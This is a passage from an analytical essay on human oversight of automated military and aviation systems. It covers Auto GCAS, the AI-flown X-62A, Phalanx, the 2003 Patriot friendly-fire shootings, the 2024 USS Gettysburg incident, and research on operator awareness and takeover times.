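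According to Fabara, an F-16 pilot can end the automatic recovery at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, recounts that an early test team let pilots always override the system because they insisted on final authority, and that extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed this attitude. The pilots who most need the recovery are those whose judgement has failed. A disoriented pilot may feel that the aircraft is rolling the wrong way and fight it, much as some drivers may have lifted their foot when the pedal shook. Requiring a deliberate, separate action to override the system makes this mistake less likely, but the override then takes longer to use when the computer is wrong.

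Sometimes no override is needed because the pilot's input matches the computer's. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The computer rolled his F-16 upright and began to pull up, and he pulled harder as he regained consciousness. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country whom the system saved after a similar blackout.

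### How many pilots the system has saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots on its own undated web page. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of the company's Israeli branch repeated its figures in December 2026, saying "at least" 13 pilots, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Because her figures match the undated page, they may not include the most recent years.

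Counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, and experts can disagree about that. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) describes three activations on F-22 fighters between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin considered only one definite. The case for the system doesn't depend on these disputed saves. In 2012, the Air Force expected it to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet, and even the laboratory's lower count already exceeds the forecast for people.

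Auto GCAS does not prevent every crash. Jedick mentions Captain William DuBois, who died in an F-16 after the Air Force had installed the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy plans to start installing it on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler jamming aircraft.

### The X-62A and its safety pilots

Auto GCAS takes control for a few seconds and flies one manoeuvre that every pilot knows, a roll and a 5-g pull. The software on the X-62A had far more freedom. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, it flew the aircraft in close-range mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot, in tests in 2023 and 2024. The software included machine learning, so engineers had trained it instead of writing a rule for each situation. This made its manoeuvres harder to predict than Auto GCAS's.

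The Air Force historically prohibited machine learning in flight, partly because there was no independent way to control it. On the X-62A, safety pilots on board provided this control, since they could disengage the software. They never had to do so during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place. When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft in May 2024, a safety pilot sat behind him, as one does on every autonomous flight, according to FlightGlobal.

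It is encouraging if a safety pilot never uses the switch, but this is weak evidence that the software is safe. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. If each flight had a 13 percent chance of requiring the switch, the safety pilot would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing all 21 without using it. The flights were also not 21 tests of the same system, because the software kept changing.

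The tests also don't show how well a safety pilot would have coped with a failure, because no failure occurred that required the pilot to step in. The X-62A's crew had great advantages over the operator of a remote robot. They felt every manoeuvre, needed no radio link, and had no more important job than watching the software. An officer directing several drones from the cockpit of another fighter would have none of these advantages, even with an identical switch.

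### Weapons that fire after the crew has armed them

A Phalanx gun's computer uses radar to measure the speed and course of approaching objects and judge whether they could hit the ship. In automatic mode, the gun then aims and fires by itself, tracks its bullets with the radar and corrects its aim. The crew can also choose a mode in which the gun fires only when a person orders it to.

The Phalanx gun is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, and a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in five seconds. Few crews could reliably judge an object and give an order in that time, so they exercise most of their control by deciding when to arm the gun and by keeping friendly aircraft out of its way. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx in the Red Sea against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile, according to US officials.

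After arming the gun, the crew can still prevent its next burst by ordering it to hold fire. This is most useful when somebody can see a mistake coming, for example when a friendly helicopter is returning to the ship. If the crew only notices the mistake when the gun fires, the order can limit the damage but not prevent it.

Two accidents show what can go wrong between arming and firing. During the Gulf War in 1991, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar, against an Iraqi missile. By the Pentagon's account, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun locked onto the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996, an American A-6 aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri, and the ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded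 that an officer had given the order to fire too early.

A person on the Yugiri ordered that particular engagement, while the crew of the Jarrett had only armed the gun, but no one on either ship chose the object that the gun fired at. The order on the Yugiri helped very little because the gun still had to identify which of two nearby objects was the target.

Crews of armoured vehicles have even less time to react. Active protection systems such as Israel's Trophy, first used in combat in 2011, detect a rocket or missile, calculate whether it will hit the vehicle, and fire at it if so. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds. That is too little time for the crew to veto the system's response, so their only real choice is whether to have the system on.

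That choice can be difficult because an interception can injure soldiers walking beside the vehicle, but switching the system off to protect them leaves the vehicle exposed, and the soldiers could also be hurt if the vehicle explodes. The case for letting the machine fire is still stronger here than for most weapons, because it fires at incoming projectiles, which are much harder to confuse with civilians than a person is.

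### Drones that continue after the operator has chosen a target

In Ukraine, small attack drones often lose contact with their operators just before they reach a target, because of jamming or because the ground blocks the signal as they descend. Some of them now fly the last part by themselves. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, examined such systems for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a recorded CSIS discussion in which she was a speaker, describes software that helps the operator recognise an object and lock onto it, so that the drone can then reach it.

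The operator flies the drone to the area and chooses the target. The drone then steers itself and tracks the target in its camera image. Bondar's 2025 CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, concludes that such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), another American think tank, similarly describes drones that use machine learning for particular tasks, such as guidance in the final approach, as steps towards full autonomy.

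How long the operator can call off the attack depends on the link. According to Bondar's study, as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, the drone flies 100 to 1,000 metres by itself, which takes 5 to 50 seconds at an assumed speed of 20 metres per second. If the link holds and the drone accepts an abort command, the operator can watch the video and abort until almost the last moment. This mode is valuable because of jamming, but if jamming cuts the link one second after the lock, the operator has only that second to abort, however far the drone still has to fly.

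Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. She calls this a three- or four-fold improvement, which is cautious, since the ranges allow anything from 3.5 to eight times. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on the same study, says that only about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's drones had such guidance at the time, and that the military wanted it on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

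These figures come from one study, not a controlled test, and both sides in the war have reasons to exaggerate. With so few of the drones in use, the best units may have received them first or saved them for the easiest targets. Cheaper versions used by ordinary units might do worse, and the enemy will have adapted. Ifri (2026), a French think tank that interviewed soldiers and manufacturers in Ukraine, treats autonomous warfare as one of the war's main technological developments, but there seems to be no public hit rate from 2026 to check Bondar's against. A hit rate also doesn't measure how often an operator would have called off the attack if the link had still worked.

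### Does a choice made in advance count as control?

In the GZERO Media interview *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar said that "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine. That is reassuring only if the operator who locks onto a target, or the crew that arms a gun, controls what happens afterwards.

The best argument that operators of these systems control the attack starts from older weapons. A gunner can't recall a shell, which may take half a minute to land, but few people would deny that the gunner controlled the shot. An operator who locks a drone onto a particular truck has usually seen it on video moments earlier, while many gunners never see their targets, and can still abort the attack if the link works. If that operator isn't in control, then hardly any long-range weapon has ever been under human control.

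People can also make better decisions before an event than during it. A crew that decides in calm conditions when to arm Phalanx can check the airspace, consult a commander and set limits. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a last-moment choice but could not use it well. Requiring a human decision for every shot might produce many decisions of that kind, in which somebody presses a button because the machine recommends it.

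However, a drone differs from a shell because its software keeps determining what the target is after the operator has chosen it. A shell flies to the point where the gunner aimed it, so if the truck drives away, the shell lands on an empty road. If the truck passes a bus and the drone's software starts following the bus instead, the drone will hit something the operator never chose. This error occurs after the operator's choice, and possibly after the link has failed, so it is hard to attribute the result to the operator's decision.

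Even if a drone follows the right truck, the situation can change before the drone arrives. The driver may have got out with his hands up, or children may have run into the road. An operator with a working link could see either change and steer away, but the drone detects only that the truck is still there. Arming a system is worse in this respect because the crew has not seen any target. It has only approved a rule about speed and direction, and something harmless may fit that rule, as the chaff near the Missouri apparently did.

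The risk that someone arrives after a person has triggered the weapon depends largely on how much time passes. Suppose people come along a quiet road at random, on average once every ten minutes. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/10), which is 0.8 percent for a drone's 5-second approach, 8 percent for a 50-second approach, and 95 percent for a weapon that stays armed for half an hour. On a busy street, where someone passes every ten seconds on average, the chance of a new arrival during the 5-second approach is 39 percent.

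Locking a weapon onto one vehicle on an empty road, a few seconds before impact, seems close enough to firing a gun to count as control. When the lock lasts 50 seconds near a market, the operator is closer to relying on nothing changing before impact. Arming a weapon gives the crew control over the conditions under which it may fire, but not over each shot, and the crew should answer for choosing those conditions badly. That may be enough control at sea with no friendly aircraft nearby, because almost anything that flies fast towards the ship is a threat, but it would be very hard to justify on a village street.

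Designers could make the drone more acceptable by having the lock expire, so that the drone abandons its attack a few seconds after losing its link. But an enemy could then defeat the drone by jamming the link earlier, which the software was meant to prevent. An army that is losing most of its drones to jamming has little reason to accept such a limit voluntarily.

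## What operators know when they have to take over

If a drone starts to follow a bus instead of the truck its operator chose, she can correct it only if she notices the mistake. She may well miss it if she has spent the past hour only watching the drone fly correctly. People who monitor automation instead of doing a task tend to lose track of the situation, and over time they lose the skill to do the task themselves. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

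### How monitoring wears down awareness

After US Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment in a job that consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). He thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone monitoring automation to sustain vigilance, because staying alert while nothing happens is hard mental work.

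Watching also takes less thought than doing. A soldier steering a robot predicts what each movement of the stick will do and notices when the prediction is wrong. When she only watches, she makes fewer predictions, so she can see the robot drift left without wondering why. Automation may also hide signs of trouble. If a track is slipping, a soldier who is steering will find herself correcting more and more, but a robot that makes the corrections itself will seem to drive normally until it can't correct any further.

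Misplaced trust often starts from sound reasoning. A soldier who has checked two hundred of a robot's decisions and found them all right can sensibly check less often. But she may then start to accept its output without looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias, and be unprepared when it makes a rare wrong decision.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions for a car journey at five levels of automation, from no help to full control by an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the system failed and people had to decide alone, those who had relied on full automation lost more time over their decisions than those who had worked at the levels in between. They could still perceive the basic facts about as well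 as people who had worked without automation, but they understood them less well. This suggests that they had processed information passively rather than stopped paying attention, since inattentive people should have done badly at both perceiving and understanding the facts.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). As machines did more, routine performance clearly improved and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and had poorer situational awareness. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. For the robot in the village street, this suggests that the soldier loses little awareness if the robot only draws a box around the man in the doorway, but more if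 it also decides how to avoid him.

Later studies have reproduced only parts of this pattern. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues gave people a simulated submarine task that included classifying nearby vessels. Automating the classification lowered people's workload without measurable harm to their awareness or their later manual work, but they were less likely to notice a wrong classification than people who only received recommendations. Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that levels of automation predict behaviour in complex work, tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. The operators may have known the plant well enough to work out what the automation did not show them. Operators also usually have more time to recover in a nuclear plant than during a missile attack.

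### When a veto improves decisions

Doing a task by hand does not guarantee awareness either. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reviews Army-funded experiments, including one at the University of Central Florida with small robots in a 1:35 scale model of an Iraqi city. When people did everything by hand, they correctly detected a possible target and stopped the robot only 37 percent of the time. Accuracy was 67 percent when the whole task was automatic, and 58 percent when the robot did the detecting and stopping but left people to identify the object. Steering evidently took up much of the attention people needed to notice things.

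A second experiment used a computer simulation in which pedestrians crossed the robot's path. The robot chose a response from its rules of engagement, and the experimenters set it to choose correctly either 60 or 90 percent of the time. In one condition, the robot acted alone. In another, it stopped and waited for the operator to approve or change its choice. In the third, it acted on its choice unless the operator overrode it.

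Operators with this veto did best overall. They corrected many of the bad choices when the robot was unreliable and lost little when it was reliable. Operators who had to approve each choice rejected correct ones more often, although people trusted this arrangement more than full autonomy.

A calculation shows how a veto can either help or harm. Suppose the machine chooses wrongly with probability *p*. The operator overrides a wrong choice with probability *h* and a right choice with probability *f*, and each override turns a wrong choice into a right one or the reverse. The probability of an error is then

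*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*,

so her overrides help only if *ph* is larger than (1 − *p*)*f*. Take an operator who catches half of the machine's mistakes and wrongly overrides a tenth of its correct choices. If the machine is right 60 percent of the time, she cuts errors from 40 to 26 percent. If it is right 90 percent of the time, she raises them from 10 to 14 percent.

An operator can err by overriding a correct shot at an incoming missile, which may kill the crew, or by allowing a wrong shot, which may kill somebody else. To avoid both errors, she has to be able to tell the machine's good choices from its bad ones. She therefore needs information the machine hasn't used, or a better understanding of the information it has.

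### What a remote operator cannot see or feel

A remote operator has to get most of this information through a screen. In *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues measured what 13 soldiers knew while they controlled an unmanned vehicle at Fort Bliss. Each soldier sat inside a moving armoured vehicle and used the robot's camera to guide it along a 3.3-kilometre desert course at up to 16 km/h. The soldiers had to guide the robot around traffic cones that were too low for its sensor to detect.

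In one condition, the soldiers steered by hand throughout. In another, the robot drove itself and they switched to manual steering when necessary. In the third, they intervened by moving a target point 20 to 60 metres ahead of the robot, which chose its own path to that point. Each soldier did two runs in each condition. About once a minute, a voice in the headphones asked about something the soldier could perceive (the robot's heading), had to understand (which way it had last left its route) or had to foresee (how long until it reached the next search area).

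| Average result | Steering by hand | Robot driving, manual takeover | Robot driving, movable target point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the course | 1,004 s | 1,426 s | 1,471 s |
| Accuracy, perceiving | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy, understanding | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, foreseeing | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Time to answer, foreseeing | 11.3 s | 8.8 s | 12.8 s |

Alban and colleagues conclude that autonomy reduces awareness, because a soldier who isn't steering has to search the display for an answer. This is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Soldiers answered questions about the future reliably more slowly with the movable target point than in the other two conditions, but they answered fastest when the robot drove and they took over by hand. They were still steering 53 percent of the time in that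 condition, so the experiment hardly tested what happens after an hour of passive watching.

The interviews give clearer evidence of a problem. The soldiers had received only half a day of training, and some described "fighting the bot" when they used the target point, because the robot did not take the path they expected. All 13 said they would use manual steering in the field, but only four said they would use the target point. They also asked for a wider field of view or more cameras, and for a camera that could turn and tilt.

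A better view does not always help operators. Barnes and colleagues describe tests of equipment that let soldiers look around through a robot's stereo camera by turning their heads. In an easy search, the equipment made no significant difference to detection, awareness or workload. In a harder search, with added sound that seemed to come from each target's direction, soldiers identified targets better, responded faster and had less workload than with a helmet display and a joystick. The equipment was too bulky for infantry, and the test doesn't separate the benefit of the sound from that of the camera.

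Remote operators also lose the vibration, tilt and engine noise that a person on board would feel or hear. A pilot on board the Predator B that crashed near Nogales would probably have known at once that the engine had stopped.

Supervising several robots divides the operator's attention further. In experiments that Barnes and colleagues review, a software assistant called RoboLeader helped people reroute up to eight robots around unexpected obstacles faster than they could by hand. When the researchers then made the assistant unreliable, operators scanned for targets better if it tended to raise false alarms than if it tended to miss problems. They could dismiss a false alarm with a glance at the map, but when they expected missed problems, they had to keep looking away from the targets to check the map. Earlier research had found false alarms more damaging, because people stopped responding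 to them. The difference probably depends on how long it takes to check an alarm, so a designer who can't eliminate false alarms should make them quick to check.

Operators who are stressed or tired have even less attention for such checks. In the scale-model city, people and robots generally made better choices together than either did alone, but this advantage disappeared when the operators' workload was high.

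### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot can engage aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more objects it can misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed during the 1991 Gulf War, because engaging a ballistic missile was too fast and complex for people to control each step.

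In 2003, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq were against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this rate, 18 percent, unacceptable.

The first was a British Tornado descending towards an air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile based on its flight path and other characteristics, including its failure to answer an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The crew launched a missile in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

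The ministry says the crew launched the missile but doesn't name the mode. Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were using automatic mode at the time. The crew could have prevented the shot in either mode. According to the British inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, much longer than the ten seconds Puscas gives for the veto in the 2003 cases.

Waiting would probably have been the best option, since the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew could also have asked their headquarters, but only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their battery lacked the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, but thought the Tornado's IFF had most likely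 lost power, in which case the codes might not have helped.

The crew would not try any of this without a reason to doubt the symbol. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The classification rules were a poor basis for this trust, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have.

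After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Less than two weeks later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for a shot, but because the batteries below him were in automatic mode, his order allowed the first available launcher to fire. He either didn't know their mode or forgot what it would do, and both are forms of mode confusion.

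The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it. Hawley doubts the launch crew was certain it had hit an aircraft. To use their veto well, the crew would have had to suspect that the ballistic missile on the screen did not exist.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight when the evidence to do so was available. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and he is probably right. Evidence that investigators can assemble over months may be of little use to a crew that has to find and act on it while a missile is in the air.

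The right to veto therefore failed mainly because the crews had little to check the computer's conclusion against. In the calculation above, *h* was close to zero. The crews' training made this worse. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

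Others put more of the blame on the machine and the people who bought it. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board also criticised poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. It said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve and resources to fix a known deficiency, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how militaries acquire and develop software contributed to the Patriot shootings and other accidents. This fits Hawley's account, since the decision to adopt Safeguard's logic came decades before crews had to supervise it in Iraq.

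The Army later increased oversight of firing decisions and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not much longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile missed by one or two plane lengths. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with parts blacked out.

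The captain, not the weapon, decided to fire, but automated systems had given him much of his information, and several of those systems were faulty. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the ship's IFF (identification friend or foe) system and in Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was failing. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shooting.

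This was especially dangerous because a missing reply can mean either that an aircraft is hostile or that the equipment is broken. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew had labelled the two jets "unknown" and mistook them for cruise missiles like those Houthi forces had been firing at the carrier group.

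Unlike the Patriot crews, people in the carrier group seem to have had enough information to correct the mistake. Investigators quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) concluded that the sailors on watch across the group had the information and the time to prevent the shooting. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer in charge of the group's watch did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The investigators also thought that physiological and psychological factors may have made it harder for the crew to understand what was happening.

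In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, suggests how the information got lost. He writes that one operator received a reply from the jet identifying it as friendly, and that another recognised its radar signals but reported them by pressing a button instead of speaking up. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its investigation, so these details are uncertain.

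In its press summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed the shooting on too little joint training, sailors who did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough, and a lack of cohesion in the carrier group. It did not mention faulty equipment. According to TWZ, however, senior officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the shooting. Breaking Defense reported that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's information. That criticism is only partly fair to sailors who did not know the equipment was faulty.

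The table separates the failures in the three shootings.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | F/A-18, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Patriot classified the aircraft as a missile; the aircraft's IFF had a fault | Interference created a false missile track | The ship's IFF and Link 16 were unreliable |
| People at the controls | Accepted the classification and fired | Readied the launchers without realising that this would cause a launch | The captain decided to fire, and his team did not correct him |
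| Organisation | Broad classification rules, missing codes, training to trust the system | Automatic mode, with a safeguard that one ambiguous order could undo | Little joint training, and equipment faults that people did not report properly |

Better automation on the Gettysburg might have identified the jets, but it would not have made the group's watch officer order a cease-fire sooner. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so its crew had few recent chances to practise correcting one another.

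### Giving operators better information and practice

The easiest improvement would be an alert that shows what is wrong. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, since the crew had flown home without knowing that theirs was faulty. The people firing need the same information. Unlike the symbol alone, a label such as "Missile: no IFF reply, one set of codes not loaded" would have given the Patriot crew a reason for doubt. We can't know whether it would have changed the outcome that night, but experiments have tested the general idea.

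*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which people directed a group of unmanned vehicles with software that recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because the software lacked information that the operator had. The display showed the plans alone, the plans with the software's reasons, or the plans with its reasons, its predictions and their uncertainty. People made better decisions when the display showed more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. Explanations therefore need not slow down someone choosing between plans, but a crew with a missile approaching may not have time to read them.

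Extra information can also be redundant. In a RoboLeader experiment that Barnes and colleagues describe, people used four robots to trap a moving vehicle. Solutions were correct 96 percent of the time when people chose the robots' end points and the software calculated the routes, and 86 percent when the software did everything, but the difference was not statistically significant. A display of how far the robots had strayed from the best solution had little effect, probably because people could already see this on the map. By contrast, the display in Mercado's experiment showed why the software preferred a plan, which operators could not work out from the map.

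Keeping the operator active should counter passive processing, and the results of Endsley and Kiris support this. But activity alone is not enough, since the sailors on the Gettysburg were busy too, and the kind of activity matters. In the scale-model city, people were most useful when they identified the objects the robot had found, which gave them a reason to look closely and used a human strength. Having to approve every choice also kept people busy, but it led them to reject good ones.

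Hawley has more confidence in practice with difficult cases, where the system is sometimes wrong and the crew has to find out why. This would teach operators when to trust the machine as well as how to use it. He criticises the "rote drills" that Patriot crews rehearsed before 2003, because a crew that knows only a fixed procedure copes with surprises as badly as the software does. But he warns that simulators cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations that require skilled intervention. His evidence comes from decades of observation rather than a trial comparing crews with and without such training.

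A machine could also monitor its operator and adjust how much it does. Wilson and Russell (2007), in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, recorded physiological signals from people controlling simulated drones. A computer used these signals to detect high mental workload and then helped the operator. Performance improved more than when the help came at random times, and improved most when the experimenters set a separate workload threshold for each person. This is good evidence that the timing of help matters, although the system detected overload rather than a loss of awareness.

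Such a system might detect that an operator is tired, overloaded or looking away, but an alert operator can still be wrong. Sensors might have shown that the Gettysburg's captain was under stress, but not that he had mistaken two jets for missiles. Checking his crew's beliefs against the carrier's records might have been more useful. The crew thought every friendly aircraft had landed, but a simple count on the carrier's deck would have shown that some were still in the air.

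## How much time a takeover needs and how much there is

An operator who understands exactly what is going wrong can still act too late. She is in time only if the delays between the first sign of trouble and the machine's response add up to less than the time available.

### Adding up the delays

The time budget runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment at which an intervention still changes the outcome. An operator who controls a robot by radio can intervene successfully only if

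*L*₁ + *D* + *U* + *C* + *A* + *L*₂ + *M* ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the time budget. The table explains the other terms. Its figures are assumptions for a soldier who is watching the screen, with her thumb on a stop button, when a man steps into the robot's path.

| Term | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *L*₁ | The picture travels to the operator | 0.25 s |
| *D* | She detects the man | 0.3 s |
| *U* | She understands that the robot will hit him | 0.2 s |
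| *C* | She chooses to stop | 0.2 s |
| *A* | She presses the button | 0.3 s |
| *L*₂ | The command travels to the robot | 0.25 s |
| *M* | The brakes begin to bite | 0.2 s |
| Total | | 1.7 s |

Adding up all the delays can overstate the time a takeover needs, because the soldier can do some steps at the same time. Suppose she has put the controls down and needs 2 seconds to look up, understand the scene and choose what to do, and 1.2 seconds to get her hands back on the sticks. If she reaches for the sticks as she looks up, both together take 2 seconds instead of 3.2. The link delays still have to be added in full, because she cannot react to a picture before it arrives and the robot cannot carry out a command before receiving it.

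Most experiments measure how long a person takes to first move the controls after a warning. This takeover time already includes *D*, *U*, *C* and *A*, so a designer who uses it should add only the link delays and the machine's response.

### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

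People who have more time evidently use more of it. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed earlier experiments and found that average takeover times rose from 1.14 seconds, when drivers had three seconds available, to 3.04 seconds, when they had seven. A driver may therefore respond slowly because she has time to check her mirrors. The countdown experiment doesn't show that drivers need 20 seconds, nor do the shortest time limits show that they need only one.

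Comparisons within the same experiment are better evidence of what speeds people up or slows them down. These are the average differences that Zhang and colleagues found:

| Comparison | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Sound alarm instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Visual task that leaves the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
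| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s |

The results for sound, anticipation and closed eyes each come from five or fewer studies, but the table suggests that a robot's operator should have an audible alarm, hold nothing but the robot's controls, and have practised the takeover recently.

Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over without any emergency, after either watching the automation or reading a newspaper. The drivers took much longer than those in published studies of urgent takeovers, and reading made their responses slower and more varied. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The researchers urged designers to consider the full range, not just the average.

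### Why the average is a poor guide

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and an intervention fails when the response is longer than the budget, however quick the others were. A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. In a 2025 preprint of the review, Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Assume that their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common skewed curve whose logarithms form a normal bell curve. The share of drivers who would be too late is then:

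| Time budget | Too late |
|---|---|
| 3.6 s (the average) | 41% |
| 5 s | 18% |
| 7 s | 5% |
| 10 s | 0.8% |

Experiments often allow seven seconds for a takeover. That is nearly twice this group's average takeover time, but one takeover in twenty would still fail. If failures were independent, an operator who faced 20 such takeovers would have a 64 percent chance of being late at least once.

Real takeovers may take longer than the curve shows. Some experiments left out drivers who never responded, so the published averages are too short. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that their results cannot establish which time budget is safe. An army that wants to limit failures to one in 10,000 cannot work out the time needed from experiments with 20 or 30 people, because such a rare delay will probably never occur in them.

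### Touching the controls and controlling well

Experiments typically measure takeover time until the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. She has only begun to control the car by then.

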